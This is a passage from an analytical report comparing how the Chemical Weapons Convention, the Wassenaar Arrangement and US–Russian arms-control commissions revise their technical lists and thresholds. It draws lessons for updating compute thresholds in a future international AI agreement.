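A state that attacks someone with an unlisted poison therefore breaks the treaty, just as it would by using a listed nerve agent. But an outdated list weakens the system for catching such a state before it attacks. The schedule rules don't require its government to declare the laboratory that makes the poison, inspectors have no routine reason to visit, and the government can ship the chemical abroad without giving notice.

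An AI agreement could copy this arrangement. It might forbid anyone to develop a model of any size for use in attacks, and use a compute threshold only to decide which developers must report their work and accept inspections. If the threshold went out of date, some developers would escape inspection, but developing models for attacks would still be forbidden. A slow amendment procedure would therefore do less harm.

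This backstop has limits even for chemicals. Kelle, in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, asks how officials are supposed to know whether someone intends a chemical as a weapon. Often they find out only when somebody uses it. A general ban on AI models meant for attacks would probably be even harder to apply, because a model that helps plan an attack may also be one that millions of people use for ordinary work.

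### Article XV step by step

*Article XV* of the convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out two amendment procedures. Under the ordinary one, a third of the parties must first ask for a special conference, where a majority of all the parties must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. Every state that voted yes must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect for anyone. With 193 parties, this means at least 97 votes and 97 ratifications, and each additional yes vote adds another required ratification.

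Paragraphs 4 and 5 provide a simpler procedure for the annexes:

1. Any party sends a proposal to OPCW's Director-General, who passes it on to all the other parties and to the Executive Council.
2. The Director-General has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate its consequences.
3. The Council has 90 days from receipt to recommend that the parties adopt or reject the proposal.
4. The parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands, whether it was for or against.
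5. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year, decides at its next session.
6. An approved change takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

If nobody objects, the process takes about 360 days at most, not counting the time needed to send notices. An objection adds the wait for the next Conference, which could be almost a year if the last one has just ended.

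The Conference treats the proposal "as a matter of substance", so delegates first look for consensus. If they fail, they wait 24 hours and try again, and then a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. One party can therefore stop a change from passing by silence, but defeating the change at the Conference takes more than a third of the voters. Any party can also object to a rejection and take the matter to the Conference, which protects unpopular proposals.

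A party that loses there cannot opt out and must comply or withdraw from the convention. Article XV does not let a party ask for more time either, whereas MARPOL does when a government gives notice that its express approval is necessary.

For most annex provisions, the simplified procedure covers only administrative or technical changes. It cannot be used to change the rules and definitions for challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another at short notice, or two sections of the annex on confidential information. But Article XV requires all changes to the Annex on Chemicals to use the simplified procedure. A government therefore cannot demand a full amendment by arguing that a new nerve agent is too important to be a technical matter. An AI agreement could set the same rule for changes to its threshold, and some drafts already borrow from Article XV.

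A proposed chemical must still meet the criteria in the annex's guidelines. For Schedule 1, these include whether anyone has developed the chemical as a weapon and whether it has much peaceful use.

### Shellfish tests and a Libyan factory

By April 2025 the parties had used this procedure successfully three times, according to the list of changes at the front of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The first change concerned saxitoxin, a nerve poison that algae produce and shellfish accumulate. The US Army had developed it as a weapon, and the United States proposed it for the schedules in 1984. According to OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014), some negotiators preferred Schedule 2, but it ended up in Schedule 1.

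This caused an unexpected problem for food safety. Laboratories use tiny amounts of saxitoxin to calibrate the tests that show whether shellfish are safe to eat. Before the convention, a supplier could deliver a sample within days. The 30-day notice rule stretched this to as much as six or eight weeks, but outbreaks of toxic algae come without warning. OPCW held a seminar on the problem in September 1998. Thirteen of the scientists there signed a statement, printed in OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998), that the notice period put lives at risk and that transfers of less than 5 milligrams would meet urgent needs.

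The parties accepted nearly the same figure. Since 31 October 1999, transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes have not needed 30 days' notice, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI*. The governments must still report each transfer, but can do so when it takes place. Adults have died after swallowing as little as half a milligram, but 5 milligrams is too little to be of use to an army.

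The change took effect 13 months after the seminar. Saxitoxin stayed in Schedule 1 because the parties had changed the rules for transferring it, not the list. In early 2000, OPCW (2000) reported that several governments were still amending their national laws to match. Finland was the first to tell OPCW that it had finished, and had timed its new law to take effect on the same day as the treaty change.

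The second change was for Libya, which joined in 2004 and wanted to convert a former chemical weapons plant at Rabta to make medicines for AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis. The convention's deadline for such conversions had passed. Libya proposed a new paragraph on 16 July 2004, with the support of 12 other states. Because this was a change to the Verification Annex, it had to be administrative or technical, and some delegations doubted that it was. *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop, reports that OPCW's legal adviser was preparing a paper to argue that it qualified.

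The Council recommended the change unanimously in October, but Germany then warned that it might have to object. The American ambassador, Javits, says in *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* that the German parliament might not have time to consider the matter within the 90 days because of the Christmas holidays. Germany seems not to have objected, and the United Nations issued its formal notice of the change on 29 July 2005, just over a year after Libya's proposal. But the warning shows a weakness in the procedure, because a government that needs only a few more weeks can get them only by objecting, which may delay the change for everyone by months.

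### Two rival Novichok proposals

Both of those changes relaxed a rule without changing the schedules. The third extended Schedule 1 to Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, later published what were said to be their structures. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but had no information to confirm the claims, and no party proposed adding Novichoks to the schedule at that time.

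On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, a chemical that was not on any schedule. Guatemala was the first to ask whether the parties should use Article XV. Two weeks later Russia urged the Director-General to draft changes to the schedules, although only a party can start the procedure. A second poisoning with the same chemical, on 30 June in nearby Amesbury, killed a woman.

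The formal process began on 16 October 2018, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. They defined the families broadly so that a weapons maker could not escape the list by slightly altering a chemical. Kelle estimates that the definitions cover about 300 billion possible chemicals, even without counting some variants. Russia complained that some of the chemicals might not be very toxic.

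Russia submitted its own five-part proposal on 29 November. The first two parts covered seven chemicals from the same Novichok families, and the third covered one Novichok that the joint proposal did not. The fourth covered a group of carbamates, a different type of nerve agent, which appeared in patents issued to the US Army in the 1980s. The fifth covered 14 other chemicals. Russia was already telling the OPCW that Western countries might have invented Novichoks, so it probably chose the chemicals in the American patents deliberately.

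The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not try to stop it. On 25 February the Council voted down the Russian proposal, mainly because the Director-General had found that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia had submitted the five groups as a package, so the other four failed too.

On 9 April, Russia objected to the joint proposal shortly before its 90 days ended. On the same day, Kelle reports, Burundi challenged the Council's decision against Russia's package. Both proposals therefore had to go to the Conference in November. Over the summer Russia suggested merging them, but the joint proposal's three sponsors refused. Russia then dropped the fifth group and submitted a modified proposal on 24 September, according to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*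 (2019).

The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The chair used a single stroke of the gavel for both, so neither side had to approve the other's proposal first. No delegation asked to speak, the adoption took a few seconds, and the delegates applauded. The changes took effect for all parties on 7 June 2020.

### The revision lag

The joint proposal took exactly 600 days to become binding. The dates come mostly from OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

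| Stage | Ended on | Days taken | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 | 60 days from the proposal |
| Council's recommendation | 14 January 2019 | 31 | 90 days from the proposal |
| Russia's objection | 9 April 2019 | 85 | 90 days from receiving the recommendation |
| Conference's decision | 27 November 2019 | 232 | Next session |
| Notification to the parties | 10 December 2019 | 13 | None stated |
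| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 180 | 180 days, unless changed |

Nearly everyone used all the time available. Russia's objection delayed the joint proposal by about eight months, since without an objection it could have taken effect in mid-October 2019. The parties might have shortened the delay by calling a special session of the Conference, as they had in June 2018 to decide who should investigate responsibility for chemical attacks. The Conference could also have set a shorter period than 180 days.

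The lag from the Salisbury attack was 826 days, or about two years and three months. More than seven months of that passed before anyone submitted a proposal.

The Government of Canada's treaty record, *Amendements à la Convention sur l'interdiction de la mise au point* (2021), gives an even later date. It lists the change to Schedule 1 as in force for Canada from 5 February 2021, although Canada had co-sponsored the change. Article XV does not allow a separate date for one party, so the date presumably reflects Canada's domestic procedure.

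Inspectors also had to wait a little longer for information. The convention sets no deadlines specific to declaring work on newly listed chemicals, so OPCW had to work them out from the existing rules. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) required notice of transfers from 7 June 2020. But a government with an undeclared laboratory already working on the new chemicals had until 2 October to declare it, if the work was to continue in 2021. An AI agreement could instead state how soon developers must report after a threshold changes.

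### What stayed off the list

The new entries left several gaps. The parties listed the third part of Russia's proposal, a single Novichok, without the closely related chemicals that someone might use instead. They also left out another family of chemicals that Mirzayanov had described. Costanzi Research, a chemist's website that catalogues the schedules, recommends adding both.

It also recommends studying the main precursors, the ingredients for making Novichoks. Schedule 1 has a separate section for precursors, and the 2019 decisions added nothing to it. A producer might therefore acquire an unlisted ingredient without triggering the controls that apply to the finished agent. An AI agreement would have a similar gap if its threshold covered finished models but not the chips used to train them.

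The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from poisoning on 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new list took effect. The OPCW found a nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries, but neither covered it. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long or sophisticated.

Broad definitions help, but the general ban would still be needed. Because of that ban, using the new agent was illegal even though it was not in Schedule 1. But the ban could not make a government cooperate. In October 2021 the United Kingdom and 44 other parties used the convention's clarification procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning. Russia sent a long set of documents that did not address their questions and accused four European governments of misusing the convention.

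### Adaptability or a bargain?

OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias said the 2019 decision demonstrated the convention's "adaptability" to changing threats. Kimball quotes him in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, a slightly misleading headline because the treaty had always banned using these chemicals as weapons. Kimball's account makes the decision sound more like a trade, in which Russia accepted the Western proposal after other states accepted Russia's additions. Kelle likewise calls the agreement a "temporary island of cooperation" amid political deadlock.

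The parties clearly struck a bargain. They adopted the proposals together, and Russia got four of its five groups, including the carbamates from the American patents. Nobody gave up much, because the Council had already seen no obstacle to listing those four. The same deal seems very unlikely if Russia had insisted on the fifth.

But the voting rule probably helped to produce the bargain. At the same session, Russia and 18 other states opposed the OPCW's budget, partly because it paid for investigators who would name those responsible for chemical attacks. They lost by 106 votes to 19, and under the two-thirds rule they would have needed 42 of those 125 votes to defeat the budget. A vote on Novichoks might have divided the parties differently, but Russia had little reason to expect that it could block the joint proposal. If any one state could have vetoed the change, Russia could have held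 out for the fifth group or kept the Novichoks off the list.

The procedure looks less adaptable when it comes to starting a change. Novichoks had been missing from the schedules since 1997, and no government proposed adding them until after an attack with one. As with CITES, the procedure can't begin until a party submits a proposal. Governments may also have had a reason to stay quiet, because describing a new nerve agent precisely enough to list it could help others make it. Governments might be equally reluctant to explain which dangerous ability had convinced them that an AI threshold was too high.

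The OPCW's text of the convention, as of April 2025, shows no change to the schedules since June 2020. The gap that the Navalny case exposed was therefore still open almost five years later.

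## The Wassenaar Arrangement: control lists revised by consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) that should need an export licence. Any member can block a change to the lists, and the others cannot later outvote it, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention they could. But Wassenaar is a political arrangement, not a treaty, and its lists have legal force only once a government puts them into its own law. Each government also decides which licences to grant.

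Thirty-three states founded the arrangement in 1996, according to the *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), who heads its secretariat. It succeeded COCOM, the committee Western governments had used to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc. Russia was a founding member, and China has never joined. The secretariat publishes the lists, so any country can copy them, and the members hold regular talks with 45 outside governments.

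### The yearly cycle

Governments submit proposals early in the year. Technical specialists from the member states, meeting as the Experts Group, then negotiate the wording and numbers. The plenary, usually in December, decides by consensus (NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*). If a member blocks a proposal, its sponsor can try again the next year.

After the plenary, each member changes its own law at its own pace. In the European Union, the Commission updates a common list under a delegated power, similar to its power over the compute threshold in the AI Act. The Council and Parliament have two months to object. The update that followed the December 2024 plenary took effect on 15 November 2025, about 11 months later, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). A proposal from early 2024 therefore took about 20 months to become EU law. The next update took effect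 on 20 November 2026 (AEB's *Check your material master*). The United States was slower with the decisions of December 2021, applying them about 14 months later, in February 2023.

### Thirty years of computer limits

Wassenaar's entry for computers is the closest historical parallel to a compute threshold. The entry sets a speed above which a computer needs an export licence, while a compute threshold is set in total operations, but faster hardware makes both kinds of limit obsolete.

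Until 2006, governments measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), using a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance. They now use weighted teraflops (WT), which are trillions of operations per second adjusted for processor type.

| Limit | Members agreed it | United States applied it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MTOPS | By 1998 | 1998 |
| 6,500 MTOPS | By early 2000 | March 2000 |
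| 28,000 MTOPS | By early 2002 | March 2002 |
| 190,000 MTOPS | December 2002 | December 2003 |
| 0.75 WT | December 2005 | April 2006 |
| 1.5 WT | December 2009 | June 2011 |
| 3 WT | December 2011 | July 2012 |
| 8 WT | December 2013 | August 2014 |
| 12.5 WT | December 2015 | September 2016 |
| 16 WT | December 2016 | August 2017 |
| 29 WT | December 2017 | October 2018 |
| 70 WT | December 2021 | February 2023 |

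By the American dates, the limit in MTOPS rose 95-fold in under six years, from 2,000 to 190,000, more than doubling each year on average. The limit in WT rose 93-fold, from 0.75 to 70, but took nearly 17 years, an average of about 31 per cent a year.

Each of these changes let exporters sell more computers without a licence, so few members had a reason to object. Lowering a compute threshold would be harder because it would impose new duties.

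National law could delay even a welcome change. A 1997 American statute requires the President to send Congress a report justifying the change 60 days before raising the computer limit for countries such as China and Russia. The United States applied most of the December 2009 changes in September 2010, but it held back the new computer limit until that report was ready, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency. The President sent the report in February 2011, and the limit rose in June, 18 months after the plenary.

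The United States also worked around a limit it considered too low. In January 2001 it let exporters send computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia under a standing exception, without individual licences (Bureau of Industry and Security, *White House Announcement of Feburary 3, 2006*, 2006). Its own control list kept the limit at 6,500 MTOPS until the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as the Bureau of Industry and Security was then called, raised it to 28,000.

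### Why the unit had to change

By the early 2000s the old formula was ranking computers wrongly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives several reasons. The formula counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap chips had begun doing in bulk for sound and video, and this could overstate the chips' scientific computing power by a factor of two. It also rated groups of ordinary processors too highly compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one operation to a long row of numbers at once and mattered more for military work. Some ratings required confidential design details, and even with those details, experts disagreed about the result.

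Raising the limit could not solve this. If the formula gives an ordinary machine a higher score than a supercomputer, any limit that exempts the ordinary machine from control also exempts the supercomputer.

People had been suggesting replacements for the old measure since 1999. In April 2005 the United States proposed a limit of 0.75 WT under a new formula it put forward with Japan. The members agreed in December, and the United States applied the change in April 2006. The formal process took a year, but settling on a better measure had taken about six. For computer software and technology, the members set a separate limit of 0.04 WT, based on the chips manufacturers expected to be making at the end of 2007. An AI agreement could also set its threshold for the year it will take effect, provided the forecast is reasonably accurate.

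The new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, is:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is how many trillion 64-bit (or longer) floating-point additions and multiplications each processor can do per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other.

A processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two such operations per cycle has an R of 0.0052, so it contributes 0.00156 WT. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a Cray supercomputer with 4,096 of these processors, joined by Cray's own network, scores 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit at the time. If a customer instead puts 4,096 processors of the same speed into four-processor servers and joins them with ordinary Ethernet, the score is only 0.00624 WT, because the formula counts only one server.

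This was presumably deliberate, since governments could hardly stop people from connecting servers that were on general sale. But it makes the formula a poor measure for AI training. Developers train large models on such clusters, and the guide also treats InfiniBand, a network common in AI data centres, as ordinary. The formula gives a chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic a score of zero, although AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, it acted outside Wassenaar and used a different measure.

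An AI agreement should therefore let its parties change the unit and the counting rules by the same quick procedure as the number. But a new unit can make it hard to see how far the limit has moved, as the switch to weighted teraflops (WT) shows. In other parts of its rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security converted 6,500 MTOPS to 0.0015 WT. At that rate, the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS would have become about 0.04 WT, but the new limit was 0.75 WT. The two scales are not strictly proportional, but the limit had clearly become much looser. Since the previous rise in the limit, the United States had licensed the export of 29 computers with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence.

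That count comes from *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO found that officials had not documented why they chose 0.75 WT over the alternatives, and that they had relied partly on a list of the world's fastest supercomputers compiled from owners' own reports. The Defense Department replied that technology changed too quickly for an exhaustive study of military uses, and that computers lasted only three to six years. This is a fair excuse for an incomplete study, but officials could have recorded how they chose the number.

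### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members added controls on spyware, after reports that European companies had sold it to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and to either take data from the device or make it run outside instructions. The new entries covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

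The trouble arose because "technology" in export law includes technical information. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes a short piece of code to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw, and sends the code to the program's maker. If the maker was in another country, the researcher might now need an export licence to report the flaw. A company could also need one when its staff in different countries discussed an attack.

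The EU applied the entries at the end of 2014, while the United States delayed them. The Bureau said in August 2014 that it would publish a separate rule in September (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*), but it did not publish a proposal until May 2015. Security companies and researchers objected almost unanimously, and Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. The Bureau dropped the proposal, and the American government returned to Wassenaar to ask for better wording.

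The members could not agree on the main fixes in 2016. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the entry on software. It still covered programs for creating or delivering intrusion software, but of the programs for operating or communicating with it, only those for "command and control" stayed on the list. The United States published its own rule in October 2021 and brought it into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

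Because the list was not binding, the United States could refuse to apply an entry it thought unworkable. But it had joined the consensus that adopted the entry, and any member could then have blocked the correction. Security researchers might have caught the mistake sooner if the governments had published a draft for comment before the plenary. An AI agreement would need such consultation even more if it defined a capability threshold in words than if it only changed a number.

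### Russia's veto

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked several additions to the lists. Wassenaar doesn't publish failed proposals, but other members' later controls suggest that these covered quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips, some high-performance chips and some types of 3D printing. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), confirms that members had proposed and discussed such items within Wassenaar before Russia vetoed them.

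The other members cannot easily remove Russia, because expulsion would also require consensus. American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). The article summarises an analysis in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says Russia values its membership partly because it can veto proposals that would harm its economy or security.

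Less contentious changes still pass. In 2024 the members added sub-orbital spacecraft and the technology for making certain metal powders used in 3D printing (Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024)). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports revised entries for items including lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. It mentions no wholly new controls. The members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea in the chair, but as of 5 December they seem to have announced no results.

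### Shared controls outside the arrangement

Spain adopted some of the blocked controls in 2023. Britain, France, Canada, Germany and the United States followed in 2024, often with nearly identical wording. They had plainly coordinated, since several of them set the same threshold for controlling quantum computers, 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). The American rule, issued in September 2024, also rewarded countries that had adopted equivalent controls by letting exporters send them the newly controlled items without an individual licence.

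The EU had a legal difficulty because Wassenaar had not adopted the blocked items, and the Commission may amend the common list only "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted (European Commission, 2025). The Commission had considered a new legal framework but managed without one. On 23 May 2025, the member states unanimously endorsed a set of additional commitments, according to ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2025). The Commission then treated these as commitments that the states had made as members of Wassenaar, and it describes them the same way in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

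It adopted the new list on 8 September 2025, and the controls took effect in November, just under six months after the endorsement. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, identifies this as the first update to include items that none of the international export-control groups had agreed. The additions have their own series of code numbers, so exporters can distinguish them from the agreed items.

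The EU's reading of its own law is a little generous, because a promise among some of Wassenaar's members is not obviously a Wassenaar commitment. The limit on the Commission's power was presumably meant to stop it from inventing controls on its own. But every EU government had agreed to the additions, and the Council and Parliament could both have objected.

The Commission did the same in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the September update added more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, again partly based on extra commitments. Individual countries can go further. Finland's national list covers graphics processors and Google's tensor processors, both of which developers use to train AI models, and other EU states may require licences for items on it (Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation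 of national dual-use control lists* (2026)). New Zealand introduced its own controls on electronics and computers in October 2025.

### Has consensus failed?

There are good grounds for saying that the Wassenaar Arrangement has failed. Russia can veto new controls, even though it is one of the main countries that the other members want to keep the controlled goods from. The members meet in plenary only once a year, and they cannot expel a state that uses its veto in bad faith. EU-wide controls on the blocked items came more than three and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the meantime, exporters had to check a growing number of national lists, and governments outside Wassenaar that copy its list still don't have the new entries.

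Russia stopped the common list from changing but did not stop any government from controlling the goods. This is a weaker argument for a non-binding list than it may seem, because most treaties that set minimum standards also let their parties adopt stricter ones. Wassenaar's advantage was that its members were used to turning an agreed text into national law without ratifying anything. The Experts Group had already given them much of the text, so a list supported by 41 governments could work almost as well as one supported by all 42.

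Consensus has therefore failed for adding contested items, but the technical work behind it is still useful. Russia's continued presence may even help, because the other members can still agree with it on corrections and deletions. They would probably lose more by closing the arrangement than by working around the veto. SIPRI found no significant effort to dismantle it in 2025.

The workaround depends on who makes the goods. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan produce most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, so their controls have an effect whether or not Russia agrees. A group of willing states could limit sales of AI chips in the same way if it included the main suppliers. The group could not enforce a training threshold this way, because a country that refused to join could let developers train above the threshold on chips it already had.

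## US–Russian arms control: changes through a joint commission

In a two-party treaty, no majority can outvote a reluctant state, so both parties must agree to every change. Neither can go ahead with a group of willing states, as most Wassenaar members did after Russia blocked new controls. But New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011 to February 2026, let a joint commission change technical rules without a new round of ratification. In the 1990s a similar commission agreed on speed limits for missile defence tests, but the US Senate insisted on its right to consent, and the limits never took effect.

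### What New START's commission could change

The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) reproduces New START's main text. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A Protocol and three annexes contained the definitions, the inspection procedures and the rules for exchanging data.

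Under Article XV, an amendment had to enter into force in the same way as the treaty, which in the United States required approval by two-thirds of the senators voting. New START entered into force ten months after it was signed. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, six more votes than the treaty needed, according to the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

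Article XV made an exception for the Protocol and its annexes. The two governments could change these in the Bilateral Consultative Commission without a vote in either parliament, as long as each side's "substantive rights or obligations" stayed the same. The commission could not change the limit of 1,550 warheads, because it was in the main text, or rewrite a Protocol definition in a way that changed which warheads counted towards that limit. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for its method of counting FLOP.

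The commission had to meet at least twice a year in Geneva unless the parties agreed otherwise. Its discussions were confidential but its written agreements normally were not, according to *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. The fact sheet describes such commissions as well-established practice. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, had one called the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. It agreed on ways to confirm the dimensions of submarine missiles and on notices for rescheduled activities, and in October 1992 it added a whole annex to one of the treaty's protocols.

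### Neutron detectors and a three-centimetre margin

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission reached eight published agreements between 2012 and 2017, beginning with *Agreement Number 1* (2012). Each took effect on the day the two delegations signed it.

Three relied on the exception in Article XV. One, from October 2015, gave the parties 120 days from the start of each year to hold their annual discussion of data from missile tests. Another, from April 2017, revised the list of American radiation detectors that inspectors could use. If a detector turned out to be able to measure anything except neutrons, the inspectors had to take it out of the country, presumably because other readings might reveal how a warhead was built.

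The third, from October 2017, changed the dates of a data exchange. The parties normally updated their figures every six months, and the next period was due to end on 28 February 2018. But the treaty's limits began to apply on 5 February, seven years after it entered into force. The commission moved the end of the period to that day so each government could see from the figures whether the other had met the deadline.

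The commission could also set numbers. When Russian inspectors counted the warheads on an American Trident II missile, a cover hid part of the missile's front section, and they needed to know that the cover was in the right place. In February 2014 the commission agreed that American staff would measure the cover's position twice in front of the inspectors. The average had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark, which was 23 or 24 centimetres depending on the cover. This tolerance made the inspections more reliable without changing how many missiles or warheads either country could keep.

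### The commission stops meeting

The commission was due to meet in Cairo in late November 2022, after Russia had stopped allowing inspections. Russia postponed the meeting the day before. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, who gave technical and political reasons, including the war in Ukraine, and said this was "not a cancellation, but a postponement". The association reported that by early 2023 Russia was refusing to set a new date.

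Russia then announced that it was suspending the treaty, effective 28 February 2023. The U.S. State Department (2025) called the suspension legally invalid and said that Russia had failed since 2022 to convene the commission as the treaty required. The United States could not hold a meeting alone. Either party to a two-party commission can block every change by staying away, whereas under MARPOL a state that does nothing lets an amendment through. The proposed US–China council for AI would have the same weakness.

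Even a working commission could not have kept New START in force, because the main text allowed an extension of no more than five years and the two governments had already used it in 2021. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published at the end of those six months, reported no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

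### How fast may an interceptor fly?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against strategic missiles, the long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union aimed at each other. From 1974 each country could have one defensive site with 100 interceptors, and the treaty banned sea-based systems. It did not limit theatre defences, which protect troops or allies from shorter-range missiles, but neither country could give them the ability to stop strategic missiles or test them "in an ABM mode".

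The treaty did not define a strategic missile. In 1972 the two governments counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s they had retired such short-range submarine missiles, while China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. If 1,400 kilometres was still the dividing line, the treaty would restrict the new theatre defences that the United States wanted after Iraq's missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War.

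Talks on a new line began in late 1993 in the Standing Consultative Commission, the ABM Treaty's joint body. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes the opening positions. The United States proposed that the treaty cover only interceptors that had demonstrated they could destroy a target flying faster than 5 kilometres per second (km/s). That was about the top speed of the Chinese missile, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7 km/s. Russia feared that theatre defences could weaken its nuclear deterrent even if nobody had tested them against strategic missiles. It proposed a threshold of 3 km/s for the target and a speed limit of 3 km/s for the interceptor.

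The limit on interceptor speed would have divided the American programmes neatly.

| System | Reported interceptor speed | Under Russia's proposal | Under the 1997 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army's THAAD | About 2.8 km/s | Permitted | Permitted if tests stayed within the target limits |
| Navy's wide-area defence, two designs | 4–4.8 km/s | Banned as a sea-based ABM system | The United States would judge whether it complied |

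Each government had chosen a number, 3 or 5 km/s, that gave the result it wanted for particular weapons, so neither number was a neutral measurement of where theatre defence ended.

In 1994 the United States offered to accept Russia's speed limit for land-based interceptors if the Navy could test faster ones up to six times a year. Republicans, who took control of Congress in January 1995, objected to the concessions, and the American government withdrew them. The two sides settled the rules for slower interceptors in November 1995 but could not agree on faster ones until Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin reached a compromise in Helsinki in March 1997. Their governments signed the agreements on 26 September 1997, nearly four years after the talks began.

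The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) treated interceptors that flew no faster than 3 km/s as automatically compliant with the ABM Treaty, as long as no target in their tests exceeded 5 km/s or had a range above 3,500 km. The commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same target limits to faster interceptors and banned space-based ones, but did not define when a faster system complied. So 3 km/s was the speed above which compliance stopped being automatic, though some critics mistook it for a speed limit.

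The American government said each country would decide for itself whether its faster systems complied, but some Russian observers thought both countries had to agree. The numbers therefore settled only the easy cases, and the Navy's system, the most disputed one, remained open to argument.

In Helsinki, the two presidents also stated that neither country planned sea-based interceptors faster than 4.5 km/s, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997). The Navy's programme at the time was reportedly just under that speed.

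Critics objected to the target limit for opposite reasons. Some arms control experts argued that an interceptor's ability would decline only gradually against targets faster than 5 km/s, so a system that stayed within the limit in tests might still stop many strategic missiles. Some Republicans feared that the United States would "dumb down" its defences to avoid arguments with Russia. A FLOP threshold has the problem the experts described, because a model just below it may be almost as capable as one just above it.

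### Clarification or amendment?

In 1993 the Clinton administration called the talks an effort to clarify the ABM Treaty, which meant that the Senate would not need to vote on the result. Congress disagreed, and provided in the defence authorisation law for 1995 that no agreement substantively modifying the treaty would bind the United States without the Senate's consent. But its members differed widely on what "substantive" meant, so they asked the administration to consult the Senate about it.

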